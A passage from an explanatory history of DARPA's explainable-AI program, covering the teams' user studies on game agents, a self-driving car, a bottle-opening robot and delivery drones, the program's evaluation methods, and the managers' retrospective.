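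Twenty-two students who had played similar games then assessed the agent, 11 with the tree and 11 with an explanation that did not look ahead. Those with the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the other group. Ten of the 11 students with the tree made at least one such statement, compared with five in the other group. Those with the tree also reported nine flaws in the agent's reasoning, compared with four. These results are encouraging, but the tree also gave people more to talk about, and the counts do not show whether their statements were correct.

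### After-Action Review for AI

The researchers realized that these participants had to invent a way of studying the agent as well as understand it. The US Army had faced a similar problem in training and devised the After-Action Review in the mid-1970s. After an exercise, soldiers discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why, and what to do differently. Oregon State adapted this method into After-Action Review for AI.

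A facilitator explains the game and the agent's objective. The user then says what should happen in the next few rounds, watches them, and describes what happened. Next, the user looks at the explanation, says why the agent acted as it did, and suggests changes to its decisions. The user repeats these steps through the game, then draws overall conclusions about the agent. In an early trial, 11 people answered the questions on index cards at every third decision. Different questions prompted different kinds of thinking. For example, people mostly discussed how to get a better result when asked what they would change, but rarely did so when asked what had happened.

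The final study compared people who followed this procedure with people who had the same explanations but no procedure. All of them knew this type of game and had no background in AI, and their task was to find ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. Those who followed the procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, against 6.3 for the others. Some of their reports must have been repeated or mistaken, since there were only ten flaws. But they found significantly more of the real flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports were correct. Dodge and colleagues do not say how many people took part.

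This is one of the program's clearest positive results with users, and the improvement came from a better way of using the explanations. The study does not show how much the explanations themselves contributed, because nobody followed the procedure without them. Predicting a move before seeing it might help even people who only watch a replay. The researchers did not test that step separately, though they thought it kept people from passively accepting the agent's moves. They came to see explanation as a form of teaching, much as the program's psychology team had.

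### Explaining agents since the program

Reward decomposition has remained useful. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses it to help developers diagnose why an agent fails to learn. A survey by other researchers, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lists several works that combine it with other kinds of explanation. Among works that explain actions by their expected outcomes, the survey counts 16 that describe the states an agent is expected to reach and 10 that describe its rewards. Ruggeri and colleagues' 2025 method also explains an action by its expected outcomes, but presents them as a sequence to show their timing, which a single value leaves out.

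Many of the agents people use in 2026 are language models that act by writing text and operating other software. They do not choose from a short list of joystick moves, and their training rewards rarely divide into categories like enemies destroyed and supplies captured, so three-state machines and reward bars will be hard to apply to them. After-Action Review should be easier to adapt because it needs only a record of decisions that a person can go through and question. However, a person can review only a small part of what an agent does in a day.

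## Explaining drones, cars and robots, 2017 to 2021

In DARPA's autonomy problem, an operator reviews one mission to plan the next. In a diagram of the problem that Gunning and Aha published in 2019, the operator's last step is to decide "which future tasks to delegate". Three teams worked on machines whose users could face this decision. Berkeley worked on a self-driving car, UCLA on a robot that opens medicine bottles, and PARC on simulated delivery drones.

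Their experiments measured different things. Berkeley's judges rated whether the car's explanations were correct. UCLA's participants rated their trust in the robot and predicted its next action. Only PARC's participants had to pick a machine for a task. People's trust ratings can differ from how much they rely on a machine, since someone who rates their trust in a car at 90 out of 100 might still keep a foot over the brake.

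### Sentences tied to a car's attention

The Berkeley team's earlier network generated plausible reasons for a bird classifier's answers, but nothing connected those reasons to the features the classifier had used. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) tried to add this connection for a self-driving car.

They trained a controller to imitate human drivers. It receives the last four frames from a dashboard camera, along with measurements such as the car's speed, and predicts the driver's acceleration and change of course. The controller divides the view into a grid of 12 by 20 cells and describes each cell with a list of numbers, *x*. It then gives each cell an attention weight, α, and passes on only the weighted sum:

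$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If nearly all the weight is on the cells around a traffic light, the rest of the scene adds almost nothing to this sum, but it can still affect the result because the controller computes the weights from the whole view.

A second network writes a sentence that describes the action and gives a reason for it, such as "the car slows down because the light is red". Kim and colleagues built three versions of this writer. With strong alignment, the writer works from the controller's own weighted sums. With weak alignment, it has its own attention weights, β, but training penalizes it when they differ from the controller's:

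$$\lambda \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\log \alpha_i - \log \beta_i)$$

In an invented example with two cells, the controller puts 0.8 of its attention on the traffic light and 0.2 on a parked car. The sum is zero if the writer uses the same weights, 0.19 if it splits its attention equally, and 0.83 if it reverses the two weights. λ sets how much this sum counts in training.

The third version produces what the researchers called rationalizations. It also has its own attention weights, but without the penalty. It receives the controller's predicted acceleration and course, so its output can describe what the car is doing, but the reason it gives can come from anywhere in the scene. In one published example, the controller's attention was on the vehicle in front. The aligned versions gave the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalization was that the car was turning right.

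Kim and colleagues thought rationalizations could help people accept self-driving cars but would be less useful for understanding what a car does. Acceptance is a much weaker goal than DARPA's "appropriate trust", because a convincing rationalization could also lead people to accept an unsafe car.

To train the explanation-writing models, Kim and colleagues paid online workers who knew US driving rules to watch 6,984 dashboard videos, more than 77 hours of driving. The workers imagined they were driving instructors and described what the driver did and why. The researchers acknowledged that these explanations are themselves rationalizations, since the workers could not know what the drivers were thinking. Nobody could write down the controller's real reasons either, so even the models aligned with the controller learned to reproduce human reasons.

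In the main human evaluation, three judges rated each explanation for 250 randomly chosen video segments. An explanation passed if at least two judges considered it correct.

| Version | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Weak alignment | 66.0% |
| Rationalization | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 62.4% |

The best version beat the rationalizations by two percentage points, or five explanations out of 250, which could easily be chance. The aligned versions also scored higher on automatic measures of similarity to the workers' sentences. But both tests measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The design is a stronger argument for alignment, because it makes it harder for the explanation generator to mention something the controller did not use.

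Alignment does not guarantee that an explanation gives the true reason for the car's behavior either. A controller may attend to a traffic light even if the light is not why the car brakes, and Kim and colleagues noted that some regions with high attention may have no effect on what the car does. They had earlier developed a method that tested whether regions had an effect, which removed about 60% of the highlighted area, but they left applying it to this system for future work.

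The researchers could also make the controller concentrate its attention on fewer cells, which makes the map easier to read. A controller with this setting fairly strong led to the sentences closest to the human ones on two of three automatic measures. Its average error in predicting acceleration was 2.68 meters per second squared, compared with 2.29 without the setting. At the strongest setting, the error rose to 5.02. The tension DARPA had assumed between performance and explainability appeared here, but it was mild until the researchers made the setting too strong.

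The controller predicted what human drivers had done in recordings, so the study had no passengers who had to decide whether to let it drive. A passenger who reads "because the light is red" learns why the car stopped this time, but not how often it misses red lights or whether it can handle snow. The data set has still been useful to other researchers. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a later data set, BDD-OIA, that takes complicated scenes from this one and adds explanations focused on the objects that influence a decision.

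### Taking advice

The sentences let a user see a mistake but not correct it. The team's next step was an "advisable" car, which accepts rules that people state in words. In the version that Jinkyu Kim and colleagues published in 2020, a rule connects an observation to an action, such as stopping when a pedestrian is crossing. Turek described advisable systems as the counterpart of explainable ones, because they change their behavior in response to explanations. He thought advice was an efficient way to add knowledge of the world that a learning algorithm had missed.

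Advice could make delegation easier. A user who notices that the car passes too close to cyclists could let it drive on the condition that it leaves more room, instead of having to put up with the problem or take the wheel. Users also need explanations to give good advice, since someone who does not know why the car drove badly may add the wrong rule. For example, a rule to stop for people near the road could leave the car standing beside a busy sidewalk.

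Turek reported that advice given as textual rules made the car safer and increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. His slides give no sample size or effect size for either claim. Users had good reason to trust the car more if it really became safer, but people may also trust a car more simply because they feel in control of it. A comparison with a car that accepted advice and then ignored it would separate these effects. Even then, a higher trust rating would not show that users took over when they should.

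### A robot that displays its plan

UCLA's team set out to give machines plans that people could read from the start. It represented tasks and scenes with and-or graphs. An "and" node splits a task into steps that must all happen, and an "or" node lists alternatives, each with a probability. According to Gunning and Aha, the team wanted to explain a system's decisions by their parts, causes and usefulness, in a dialogue that took account of the user's intentions. It planned to use the same representation for networks of video cameras, simulated household robots and cars in a driving game.

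*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a real robot that opens medicine bottles with safety caps. This task is a good test for explanation because it depends mainly on how hard the hand presses, which video doesn't show. The researchers used a glove with force sensors to record 64 human demonstrations on three bottles: one without a lock, one with a cap that must be pushed and twisted, and one with a cap that must be pinched.

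The robot learned two models from these demonstrations, a symbolic planner and a haptic (touch) model. The symbolic planner is an and-or graph of actions. The haptic model is a set of neural networks that converts the forces on the robot's gripper into the equivalent forces on a human hand, then predicts what the person would have done next. A third component combines the two models.

In a simplified, invented example, the robot has just grasped a cap. The graph gives a probability of 0.6 to a push and 0.4 to a pinch, and does not allow a twist yet. Based on the forces, the haptic model gives 0.2 to a push, 0.5 to a pinch and 0.3 to a twist.

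| Next action | Planner | Haptic model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Pinch | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Twist | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The robot pinches the cap. The planner alone would have made the robot push, and the haptic model alone could have made it twist too early if its reading had been slightly different.

The graph is readable because people labeled the actions in the demonstrations, much as people had chosen the variables in MYCIN. The researchers also designed each basic movement by hand. The robot can reorder these movements but cannot discover a new kind of movement.

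Edmonds and colleagues had the robot try to open five bottles, two of which were not in the demonstrations, 31 times each. The combined system opened the bottles significantly more often than either model alone. The two models did about equally well overall, though the haptic model was better on the pinch cap and its performance dropped more on the new bottles.

### Trust in the robot

The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched two videos of the robot with the same bottle, one where it succeeded and one where it failed. One group saw only the videos. A second also saw the planner's graph as the robot chose each step, a third saw a picture of the gripper that turned from green to red with increasing force, and a fourth saw both displays. The fifth group read a summary of the key actions at the end of each video, for example three pushes and three twists of the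 cap.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation and repeatedly predicted the next of eight possible actions, so guessing would give 12.5%. Edmonds and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (2019) give the averages:

| Explanation | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
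|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Plan | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Plan and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

Compared with no explanation, the two displays together raised trust by about 0.6 standard deviations and correct predictions by about 0.9. The prediction result is more solid. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, and with a strict correction for this, none of the differences in trust would be statistically significant, while the gains in prediction from showing the plan, with or without the forces, still would be. Those gains are also impressive because participants no longer had the explanations in front of them, so they must have learned something about how the robot works.

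It is less clear that the higher trust was appropriate. All the groups had the same evidence of the robot's ability, having seen it succeed once and fail once. Edmonds and colleagues suggested that the live plan gave people a sense that the robot was actively making rational decisions. If so, an incompetent robot that displayed a tidy plan might gain trust in the same way. The study did not compare ratings with the robot's success rate. The program's software page, XAITK's *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, describes the displays as effective at "promoting human trust", which is not the same as making trust appropriate.

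Edmonds and colleagues used prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, reasoning that people trust what they can predict. But a person can also predict accurately that a robot is about to fail. In their study, the group given the text summary predicted the robot's behavior significantly better than the group given no explanation, yet trusted it slightly less.

The researchers' best-known conclusion is that the parts that make a system work may not be the parts that increase people's trust in it. The robot needed the haptic model to open the hardest cap, but showing people the forces did not significantly increase their trust. This result supports only a weak form of the conclusion, because the two models contributed about equally across all the bottles, and the combined system had both the best performance and the highest trust rating.

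The experiment offers little help to someone deciding which bottles to leave to the robot. The robot failed more often on more complex locks, so a useful explanation would help people see that a pinch cap is risky. Participants instead predicted the robot's next step with a bottle they had already watched it handle. Being able to do this would help a person who works beside the robot and needs to know when to step in, but it does not show that participants could judge an unfamiliar bottle.

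Ratings can also miss changes in behavior. Rosenthal and Carter's *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (2020) measured a supervisor's trust with both a dual-task experiment and a survey. The effect of an explanation faded after people had watched several trials, and their survey answers did not reflect how their trust had changed. A single rating after two videos, like UCLA's, could miss both effects.

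In 2022 Luyao Yuan and colleagues, including several of the bottle robot's developers, studied how robots can learn the priorities of the person delegating to them. In their game, a person works with a team of simulated scout robots toward several goals, such as saving time and exploring the area, but only the person knows at first how much each goal matters. The robots propose moves, explain them, and infer the person's priorities from the feedback. Yuan and colleagues reported that people and robots could reach a shared understanding during the game. Users need this as well as competence, since a scout that explores expertly doesn't help someone in a hurry. Because the person gives feedback throughout, the game does not test when they could safely stop.

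### Choosing between two drones

PARC's system, COGLE ("common ground learning and explanation"), came closest to serving the operator DARPA originally had in mind. PARC announced the multimillion-dollar contract in July 2017, and the key idea then was to connect the concepts people use with the abilities a machine has learned (Printed Electronics Now, 2017). Common ground had a narrower meaning here than in the psychology team's work. It mainly meant that the user and the system would agree on which terms to use in explanations and what they meant.

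Gunning and Aha described three layers. In the learning layer, neural networks learn to fly the drone and form abstractions that summarize its situations and actions. The cognitive layer uses ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thinking, to help connect these abstractions to symbols that people can use. The explanation layer presents the result. For example, if the networks have learned an internal pattern that becomes active when the ground ahead rises faster than the drone can climb, the cognitive layer might connect it to the word "ridge", and the explanation layer would mark the ridge on a map. The cognitive layer is the weak point because the word may fit the pattern only loosely, as with the labels from network dissection.

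The cognitive models could also represent the user. XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag* describes a tool that models the AI and the human performer in the same framework to show what each takes into account. If a user's choices depended on distance and the drone's choices depended on altitude, a system could in principle detect the mismatch and explain altitude first.

PARC originally planned to show a drone's flight as a series of explainable segments, and to let users examine the drone's abilities and predict how it would do on a mission. The finished system gave users a more specific task. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes simulated missions to deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. For each mission, the user has to determine which of two AI-controlled drones is better. The risks depend on the terrain, the mission's goals and the drone's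 decisions in flight.

COGLE explained the drones in three ways. "What" explanations compared in words what each drone did on the mission. "Why" explanations attributed the differences to the drones' abilities, which the team had identified through experiments with counterfactuals, or altered situations. For example, if a drone flew safely over a valley but crashed after someone added a tower, the team would learn that the drone had trouble with towers. "Where" explanations marked risks on the map, including obstacles a user might have overlooked.

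The user study tested whether these explanations taught people to pick the better drone by themselves. Participants made their choice before they saw the explanation, so it could help them only on later missions. Stefik and colleagues called this a "model induction" study, though here the user rather than a program had to work out how the drones behaved.

PARC's explanations had only a small effect. Participants did not learn to weigh the factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did. This result is more discouraging than UCLA's, but the test was more relevant. UCLA's bottle robot repeated a short routine, and participants only had to name its next step, while PARC's participants had to compare two imperfect pilots on missions where the factors interact. UCLA's gain in prediction therefore gives little reason to expect that people would also delegate better.

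Stefik and colleagues attributed much of the difficulty to the number of ways a mission's features can combine. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, so a user who studies 20 missions sees at most 2% of them. An accurate explanation of one mission may be of little help with the next, where the same ridge matters less because the drone has to fly higher anyway. Oregon State's review procedure, by contrast, helped people find flaws in an agent's reasoning, but they did not have to master the game well enough to choose between agents.

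The team concluded that explanations would be more useful before the user's decision. The user would see both flight plans with their explanations, then decide whether to accept the system's recommendation for that mission. Users would no longer have to remember a complete mental model of each drone between missions, because the system would point out the ridge when it mattered. Since the drones make flight plans, an operator could have them plan a future mission and check the explanations before launch.

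This was a proposal drawn from reflection on the study, and testing it would require including bad plans to see whether people still reject them. Choosing between two drones also leaves out part of an operator's job, because the right answer may be to send neither. The PARC team recognized that every available drone might lack some necessary skill, and it demonstrated a way to combine the knowledge of several imperfect AI pilots into better plans than any of them found alone. This improves the choices, but someone still has to decide whether the best one is good enough.

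## How the program measured explanations, 2018 to 2021

The teams measured such different things that nobody can tell from their results which team explained its system best. DARPA had planned to avoid this by having all the teams work on common test problems and having the Naval Research Laboratory measure their systems in the same way.

### The plan of 2016

In its slides for bidders, DARPA sorted the possible measures into five groups:

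- User satisfaction, or how clear and useful people say the explanation is.
- The user's mental model. People might have to explain a single decision, list the system's strengths and weaknesses, or predict what it will do and how they would need to intervene.
- Task performance, or whether people make better decisions with the explanation. The evaluator could also set artificial tasks to find out what they had understood.
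- Trust, meaning whether people go on to use the system appropriately.
- Correctability, or whether people can find the system's errors and fix them. This was the "extra credit".

DARPA also planned three levels of testing. Developers would run automated tests as often as they liked, collect judgments from Mechanical Turk workers perhaps once a month, and hold intensive tests once a year with people doing more complex tasks. The automated tests provide the least information about users. With RISE's deletion test, for example, a developer can quickly check whether a heat map marks pixels that the model needs, but not whether anyone understands the map. Gunning and Aha accepted that an automatic score would be convenient but could not replace experiments with people.

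The teams were to work on the common problems in the second phase. According to DARPA's call, the evaluator would give them training data or a simulator and describe the tasks that users might face. It would vary the problems, so that nobody could tailor a system to one test, and make them gradually harder. Once a team had trained its model and added an interface, the evaluator would measure the model's accuracy and the effect of the explanations on users. It would also test existing machine-learning methods with a basic interface as a baseline.

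The evaluator was to supply the participants and analyze the data. DARPA also asked bidders to suggest problems that might grow into an open international competition.

### Four conditions

In the first phase, the teams chose their own problems and ran their own experiments. The Naval Research Laboratory, with help from Hoffman's psychology team, gave them a template with four conditions. The last column of this table shows invented results for an analyst who makes 100 decisions in each condition.

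| Condition | What the analyst works with | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | The team's system, with its explanations switched off | 76 |
| With explanation | The same system, explaining every output | 83 |
| Partial explanation | The same system, with the heat map removed but the sentences left in | 82 |
| Control | A state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself | 80 |

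Adding explanations produces seven more correct decisions. Removing the heat map reduces that gain by only one, so most of it comes from the sentences. But without explanations, the team's system does four points worse than the control, which suggests that the team gave up some accuracy to make its model explainable. The net gain over the control is three points. A team that ran only the first two conditions would report a gain of seven points and miss that four of them made up for a weaker model.

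Many of the teams' experiments had no such control. Oregon State's tank game and UCLA's bottle robot both compared full explanations with partial ones and with none, but everyone in each experiment watched the same agent or robot. These experiments can show how the explanations affected people, but not whether people would have done just as well with the best ordinary system, which is the comparison that matters if explainability reduces performance.

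The laboratory's list of measures was close to DARPA's original one, but it added the goodness of the explanation and left out correctability.

### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

A high trust rating can hide worse decisions, as another invented example shows. An analyst checks 100 videos for loading, and the system's yes-or-no answer is right for 70 of them. The analyst accepts or overrules each answer. Overruling a wrong answer leads to a correct decision, and overruling a right answer leads to a mistake, so

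$$\text{correct decisions} = \text{right answers accepted} + \text{wrong answers overruled}$$

| Explanation | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | All answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Persuasive | 64 | 20 | 84 | 74 |
| Revealing | 60 | 5 | 65 | 85 |

With the persuasive explanation, the analyst accepts 14 more answers and would probably report more trust. But ten of those answers are wrong and only four are right, so the analyst makes six more mistakes overall. The revealing explanation makes the analyst more accurate, though also more suspicious. A researcher who measured only trust would therefore choose the worse explanation.

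To avoid this, researchers have to count separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Rutgers did so in its X-ray study, but Texas A&M did not in its fake-news study.

### From common problems to a score for studies

The teams had their first formal evaluations in the fall of 2018 and discussed the results at a program meeting that winter. Gunning presented highlights in a 2019 talk. Ben Glickenhaus and Justin Karneeb of Knexus Research, a company working with the Naval Research Laboratory's David Aha, wrote a report on this phase, dated May 16, 2019.

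By then the plan for the second phase was changing. DARPA had called it "Comparative Evaluations" in 2016. Gunning and Aha called it "Government Evaluations" in the schedule they published in 2019, and the developers would help select the problems. The managers eventually dropped the common problems. They explained in 2021 that it had quickly become clear that trying a variety of approaches in many domains would be more valuable.

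The evaluator had little to compare. For the final year, a group led by Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory built the Explanation Scoring System, which numerically scored the quality of each XAI team's user study. It covered the task, domain, explanations, interface, users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis.

For a study like PARC's, a reviewer might ask whether choosing between two drones resembles an operator's real work, whether the participants know enough about flying to make the choice, and whether the team stated in advance what it expected to find. (These questions are illustrations; the managers published the list of elements without the points for each.)

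The system's name is misleading because the score applies to the study, not the explanation. A careful experiment could score high even if it showed that an explanation was useless. *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) offered the psychology team's eight-level scorecard for appraising the AI systems themselves, but it doesn't measure how much an explanation helps either.

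*Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* (Hoffman, 2022) listed common faults in research on explanation, including missing controls, confounded variables and samples that were much too small or too large. It also criticized researchers for testing too many hypotheses at once, giving participants too many rating scales and relying on "marginal significance". Hoffman's own team had relied on marginal significance when it validated its satisfaction scale. An outside reviewer who sees a study's design before it begins can catch such faults in time to fix them, whereas a shared test problem would not have improved a badly designed questionnaire.

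Dropping the common problems also let the teams explore more. A single data-analysis problem would hardly have suited X-rays, cooking videos and news stories, and it would have unfairly favored the team whose method happened to fit it best.

Nobody could compare the teams, because each method had its own test. UCLA's displays improved people's predictions by about three times as many percentage points as Rutgers' explanations did, but UCLA's participants were predicting the next move in a familiar routine, while Rutgers' workers were predicting a classifier's answers to new photographs. DARPA had wanted a portfolio that would let developers choose among methods, and this choice is difficult without comparable results.

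The managers could have kept some shared tests without giving up the variety. Gunning and Aha list visual question answering among the first problems for four teams, and the strategy game StarCraft II for three. If the evaluator had run one common experiment on each problem, it could have compared several kinds of explanation directly while the teams continued their other work.

Researchers outside the program have the same difficulty. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes DARPA's measures and guidelines as an important focal point for the field, but notes that methods are hard to compare between studies. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* found that many researchers still used evaluation methods they had designed themselves. A shared list of measures is of limited help when each study uses a different task. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf,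 Teso and Daly, reports on a seminar that worked on reusable experiment designs, which would revive part of what DARPA had planned in 2016.

### The participants

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers guided 1,900 of them in person or over video, and the other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example on Mechanical Turk.

This was more testing than was usual in the field, where researchers often did none. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* describes how researchers there selected explainable AI papers that made claims about people and checked whether anyone had tested the explanations with human participants. Hoffman searched for reports from the program's years and found only 28 that included real examples of machine-generated explanations. Six of those measured how well people and AI performed together with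 different types of explanation.

The total is less informative about the strength of any one result, because it combines studies with different tasks and systems and can't be treated as one large sample. About 85% of the participants were unsupervised, which corresponds to the middle of DARPA's three levels of testing. Studies with practitioners could be very small. Rutgers' X-ray study, for example, had eight participants. Hoffman recommended that evaluations include practitioners and represent the real context of their work.

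### Six takeaways

Turek presented six takeaways from the user studies to the National Academies in July 2021. His slide gives no effect sizes, and the only report it cites is from May 2019, two years before the program ended. Most of the support for the takeaways has to come from the teams' own publications.

Users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions, according to Turek, and some of the teams' trust ratings are consistent with this. For example, Charles River's interface increased trust among 22 people working on a pedestrian-detection task. But preference is a poor guide to usefulness. In the SRI team's *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), 90 people rated several kinds of explanation and used them to predict how the system would perform. The explanations they rated as more helpful did help when the system was accurate, but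 were more misleading than the others when it was inaccurate.

That result also complicates Turek's claim that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong. The claim still has better support than most of the others, because SRI's and Rutgers' prediction experiments both suggest it is true.

SRI's image-guessing game, *Can You Explain That?* (2019), suggests how this can happen. Good explanations exposed the system's wrong answers, so players could discount them. Yet across all the games, correct explanations gave no advantage, and incorrect ones may have made players disbelieve right answers. Explanations seem to help with a failing system if they fail less often than its answers do. Turek added that they are particularly valuable in unusual cases, but explanations can fail there too, as Oregon State's simplified Breakout agent did.

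Another takeaway was that explanations improve performance only if the task is difficult enough. This is partly arithmetic, since a user who already makes 97 correct decisions out of 100 can gain at most three. A proper test would vary the difficulty while keeping the system and the explanations the same, and the slide cites no experiment that did this. A task can probably also be too difficult for explanations to help much. PARC's drone missions were difficult, and its explanations had only a small effect.

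Turek also warned that the mental effort of interpreting explanations can hinder users. The main support comes from Oregon State, where Dodge and colleagues came to believe that participants were using up their energy inventing a way to study the agent. AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) reports that success varied widely among people who explored the agent in their own way, and that the structured review made results more consistent. DARPA was impressed enough to fund the team for another year.

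This is good evidence that people need a procedure, but weaker evidence about mental load, because the procedure also gave them useful questions to ask. In the team's earlier tank experiment, the group with the most to read did well, so more information does not always overload people.

The takeaway that measures can change over time is well supported but vague. The timing of measurement mattered in the psychology team's diagnosis experiments and in Rosenthal and Carter's robot study, but Oregon State's participants did not get better at predicting the tank. Researchers should measure more than once, but they cannot use this takeaway to predict whether an effect will grow or fade.

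The claim with the narrowest support is that letting users give advice raises trust significantly more than explanations alone. It rests on Berkeley's work on a self-driving car.

### Outside evidence on overreliance

Other researchers have often struggled to show that explanations help more than no explanation, according to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies. Studies that only compare types of explanation avoid this problem, because one type always does better, but they don't show whether explanations help overall. The survey also mentions random explanations as a baseline, which would show whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence.

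Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested overreliance more directly. People judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

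Bansal's result seems to contradict Turek's claim that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, but the tasks were different. Participants in the Rutgers and SRI studies had to predict what a system would do, and an odd explanation is a useful sign that the answer will be odd too. Bansal's participants had to decide whether to adopt the AI's answer, which is much closer to the job of DARPA's intelligence analyst. His result should therefore count for more in judging whether explanations would help an analyst. The program's own fake-news study, where people also made their own decisions, partly supports this result, since adding explanations to the detector's predictions brought no significant improvement.

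A later meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference. Explanations could still work well on some of the tasks included in that average. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than either alone.

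The Naval Research Laboratory's template made this kind of loss easy to miss because none of its four conditions has people doing the task alone. Suppose the analyst who made 83 correct decisions with the explainable system would have made 86 with no system. A team following the template could still report that its explanations added seven correct decisions, without finding out that the analyst did better alone.

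## How managers and researchers judged the program, 2021 to 2023

Gunning and Turek, who had managed the XAI program, published an assessment of it in *Applied AI Letters* in 2021. They wrote it with Vorm, who had led the evaluation, and Jennifer Wang, a contractor who gave DARPA technical support. The four set out to cover the program's failures as well as its successes, but the teams and the psychologists were more open about failure.

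### No universal solution

The managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a medical review board, and the managers expected AI systems to need the same flexibility. They thought systems that could automatically adjust their explanations to each kind of user were still far beyond the state of the art.

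DARPA had started with a narrower idea of the user, the analyst or operator who depends on a system's output. Gunning, Stefik and colleagues (2019), in *XAI*, a short article for *Science Robotics*, widened this to three groups:

- People who rely on the system's decisions, such as analysts, judges and operators.
- Developers and test operators, who want to know where the system needs improvement.
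- Policymakers, who want to know whether it is fair.

These groups need different things. A judge may want the reason for one decision, but a policymaker needs to know how the system treats thousands of people, which even a perfect explanation of one case will not show.

The claim that different users need different explanations is plausible, but the program hardly tested it. DARPA had not asked the teams to tailor their explanations to different users, and most published experiments gave several kinds of explanation to one kind of participant. A proper test would give the same set of explanations to different groups, such as developers and analysts, and check whether different explanations worked best for each group.

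Gunning and colleagues also distinguished explaining a decision from explaining a system's competence. They wanted users to learn whether a system had blind spots, including kinds of solution it could never find. For example, a delivery drone might be unable to find routes around a mountain, and an explanation of the route it chose would not reveal this.

### Measurement, mixed teams and the "AI apocalypse"

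In the same 2019 article, Gunning and his coauthors wrote that researchers had no common way to measure whether an explainable system was more intelligible to its users than an ordinary one. Two years later, after tests with thousands of participants, the managers still wanted measures that were well established, well understood and easy for developers to use, even though evaluation was one of the program's three technical areas.

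They were more confident about experimental design and wrote that the program had "demonstrated definitively" the importance of careful user studies. The program produced good examples of how a weak design can mislead, such as trust ratings that rise whether or not people's decisions improve. But the retrospective does not report how individual studies scored on the evaluators' scale, so readers can't check whether the better-designed studies reached different conclusions.

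The managers also reported that the most effective teams combined computer science with human-computer interaction or experimental psychology. They did not name these teams or say how they had judged effectiveness. DARPA had asked every team for this combination in 2016, which would have left few teams without it for comparison. The managers found that researchers tended to stay within their own fields and often needed a push to work across them. They suggested that explainable AI might one day become a separate discipline.

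They described the program as a catalyst for research inside and outside it. They ended by recalling that in 2015 the press had been full of speculation about superintelligence and a coming "AI apocalypse", which they said had since faded to "a distant curiosity". They wrote this about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The dismissal seems premature in 2026, when some of the people who build the most capable systems are publicly warning of catastrophe.

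### What the retrospective leaves out

The managers named only two parts of the plan that the program did not carry out: the psychology team's computational model of explanation and the set of common test problems. They presented dropping the test problems as an improvement. They did not mention PARC's weak results with drone operators, or the experiments in which explanations failed to improve people's decisions. They gave the total number of participants but no effect sizes.

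The authors were also judging their own program. The government evaluator was some check on the teams' optimism but not on the agency's, and the head of the evaluation then helped write the agency's assessment.

The managers also helped edit the teams' accounts, which *Applied AI Letters* collected in 2021. The British Library's record of one account lists Gunning and Vorm among the guest editors. The teams nevertheless reported disappointing results.

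### Explanations that people can edit

Raytheon BBN's EQUAS team reported in *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) that static explanations helped people estimate how competent the system was overall, but only slightly improved their predictions of whether it would get a particular question right.

One of the better results came from teaching people to identify birds. To explain why a classifier had labeled a photograph an eared grebe and not a horned grebe, the software took a second photograph that the classifier had labeled a horned grebe. It then searched for a small region in each photograph such that pasting the second region over the first pushed the classifier toward "horned grebe." Together, the two regions show what separates the species for the classifier. Participants saw these pairs when they made mistakes in training, and later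 classified new birds from memory. They were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 74.3% for people trained with Grad-CAM heat maps and 71.1% for people trained without explanations.

This supports the psychologists' advice to explain by contrast. But the participants were learning about birds, so the experiment does not show that they understood the classifier better.

The team also tested a general explanation of its question-answering system, which its researchers wrote by hand after exploring the data. (Klein, of the psychology team, suggested the idea.) It consisted of four rules:

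1. The system is almost always right when the answer is a sport, an animal or a location.
2. It is almost always wrong when it has to read letters or numbers.
3. When the question is "how many", it is usually right if the answer is two, sometimes right if the answer is one, and usually wrong otherwise.
4. In all other cases, use your judgment, knowing that the system is right slightly more often than wrong.

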